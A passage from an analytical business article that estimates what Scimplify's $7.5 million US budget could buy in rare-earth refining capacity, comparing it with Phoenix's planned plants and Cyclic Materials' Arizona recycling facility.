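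CuspAI and Orbital could eventually become Scimplify's customers, since a company that designs a material needs someone to work out how to make it and find a plant to produce it. But they aren't evidence that AI shortens that work.

### What $7.5 million would buy in the US

Scimplify has set aside $7.5 million for the US, a tenth of the round Phoenix raised for Exeter and 2% of the planned cost of Rochester. Rochester would cost about $85,000 per ton of annual oxide capacity. At that rate, $7.5 million would pay for about 90 tons of annual capacity.

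Even that is optimistic, because small plants usually cost more per ton. A plant needs permits, a testing laboratory and waste treatment whether it makes 90 tons or 4,400. If the whole output were neodymium–praseodymium oxide and Scimplify sold it at Mountain Pass's guaranteed price of $110 a kilogram, it would bring in about $9 million a year, less than 5% of Scimplify's claimed run rate.

Recycling might need less money than refining ore, but it still takes substantial capital. Cyclic Materials, a Canadian recycler, raised $75 million in August 2026 to expand in the US (Mishra, 2026, *Cyclic Materials raises $75m to expand rare earth production in US*). The next month it opened a plant in Arizona that can process 25,000 tonnes of discarded components a year (Arnoldi, 2026, *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*). The plant will recover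 a much smaller weight of rare earths, since most of a discarded motor is steel and copper.

Scimplify's budget would more realistically cover a laboratory and a pilot line, or equipment for one step at a partner's site. Phoenix says its Freedom Facility will buy material from mines and recyclers, so Scimplify's partner plants could sell Phoenix mixed rare earths from magnet scrap. That would spare Scimplify the cost of a separation line. But Phoenix would then have much of the control over the price, and Scimplify would have to wait until at least 2028 for the plant to open.
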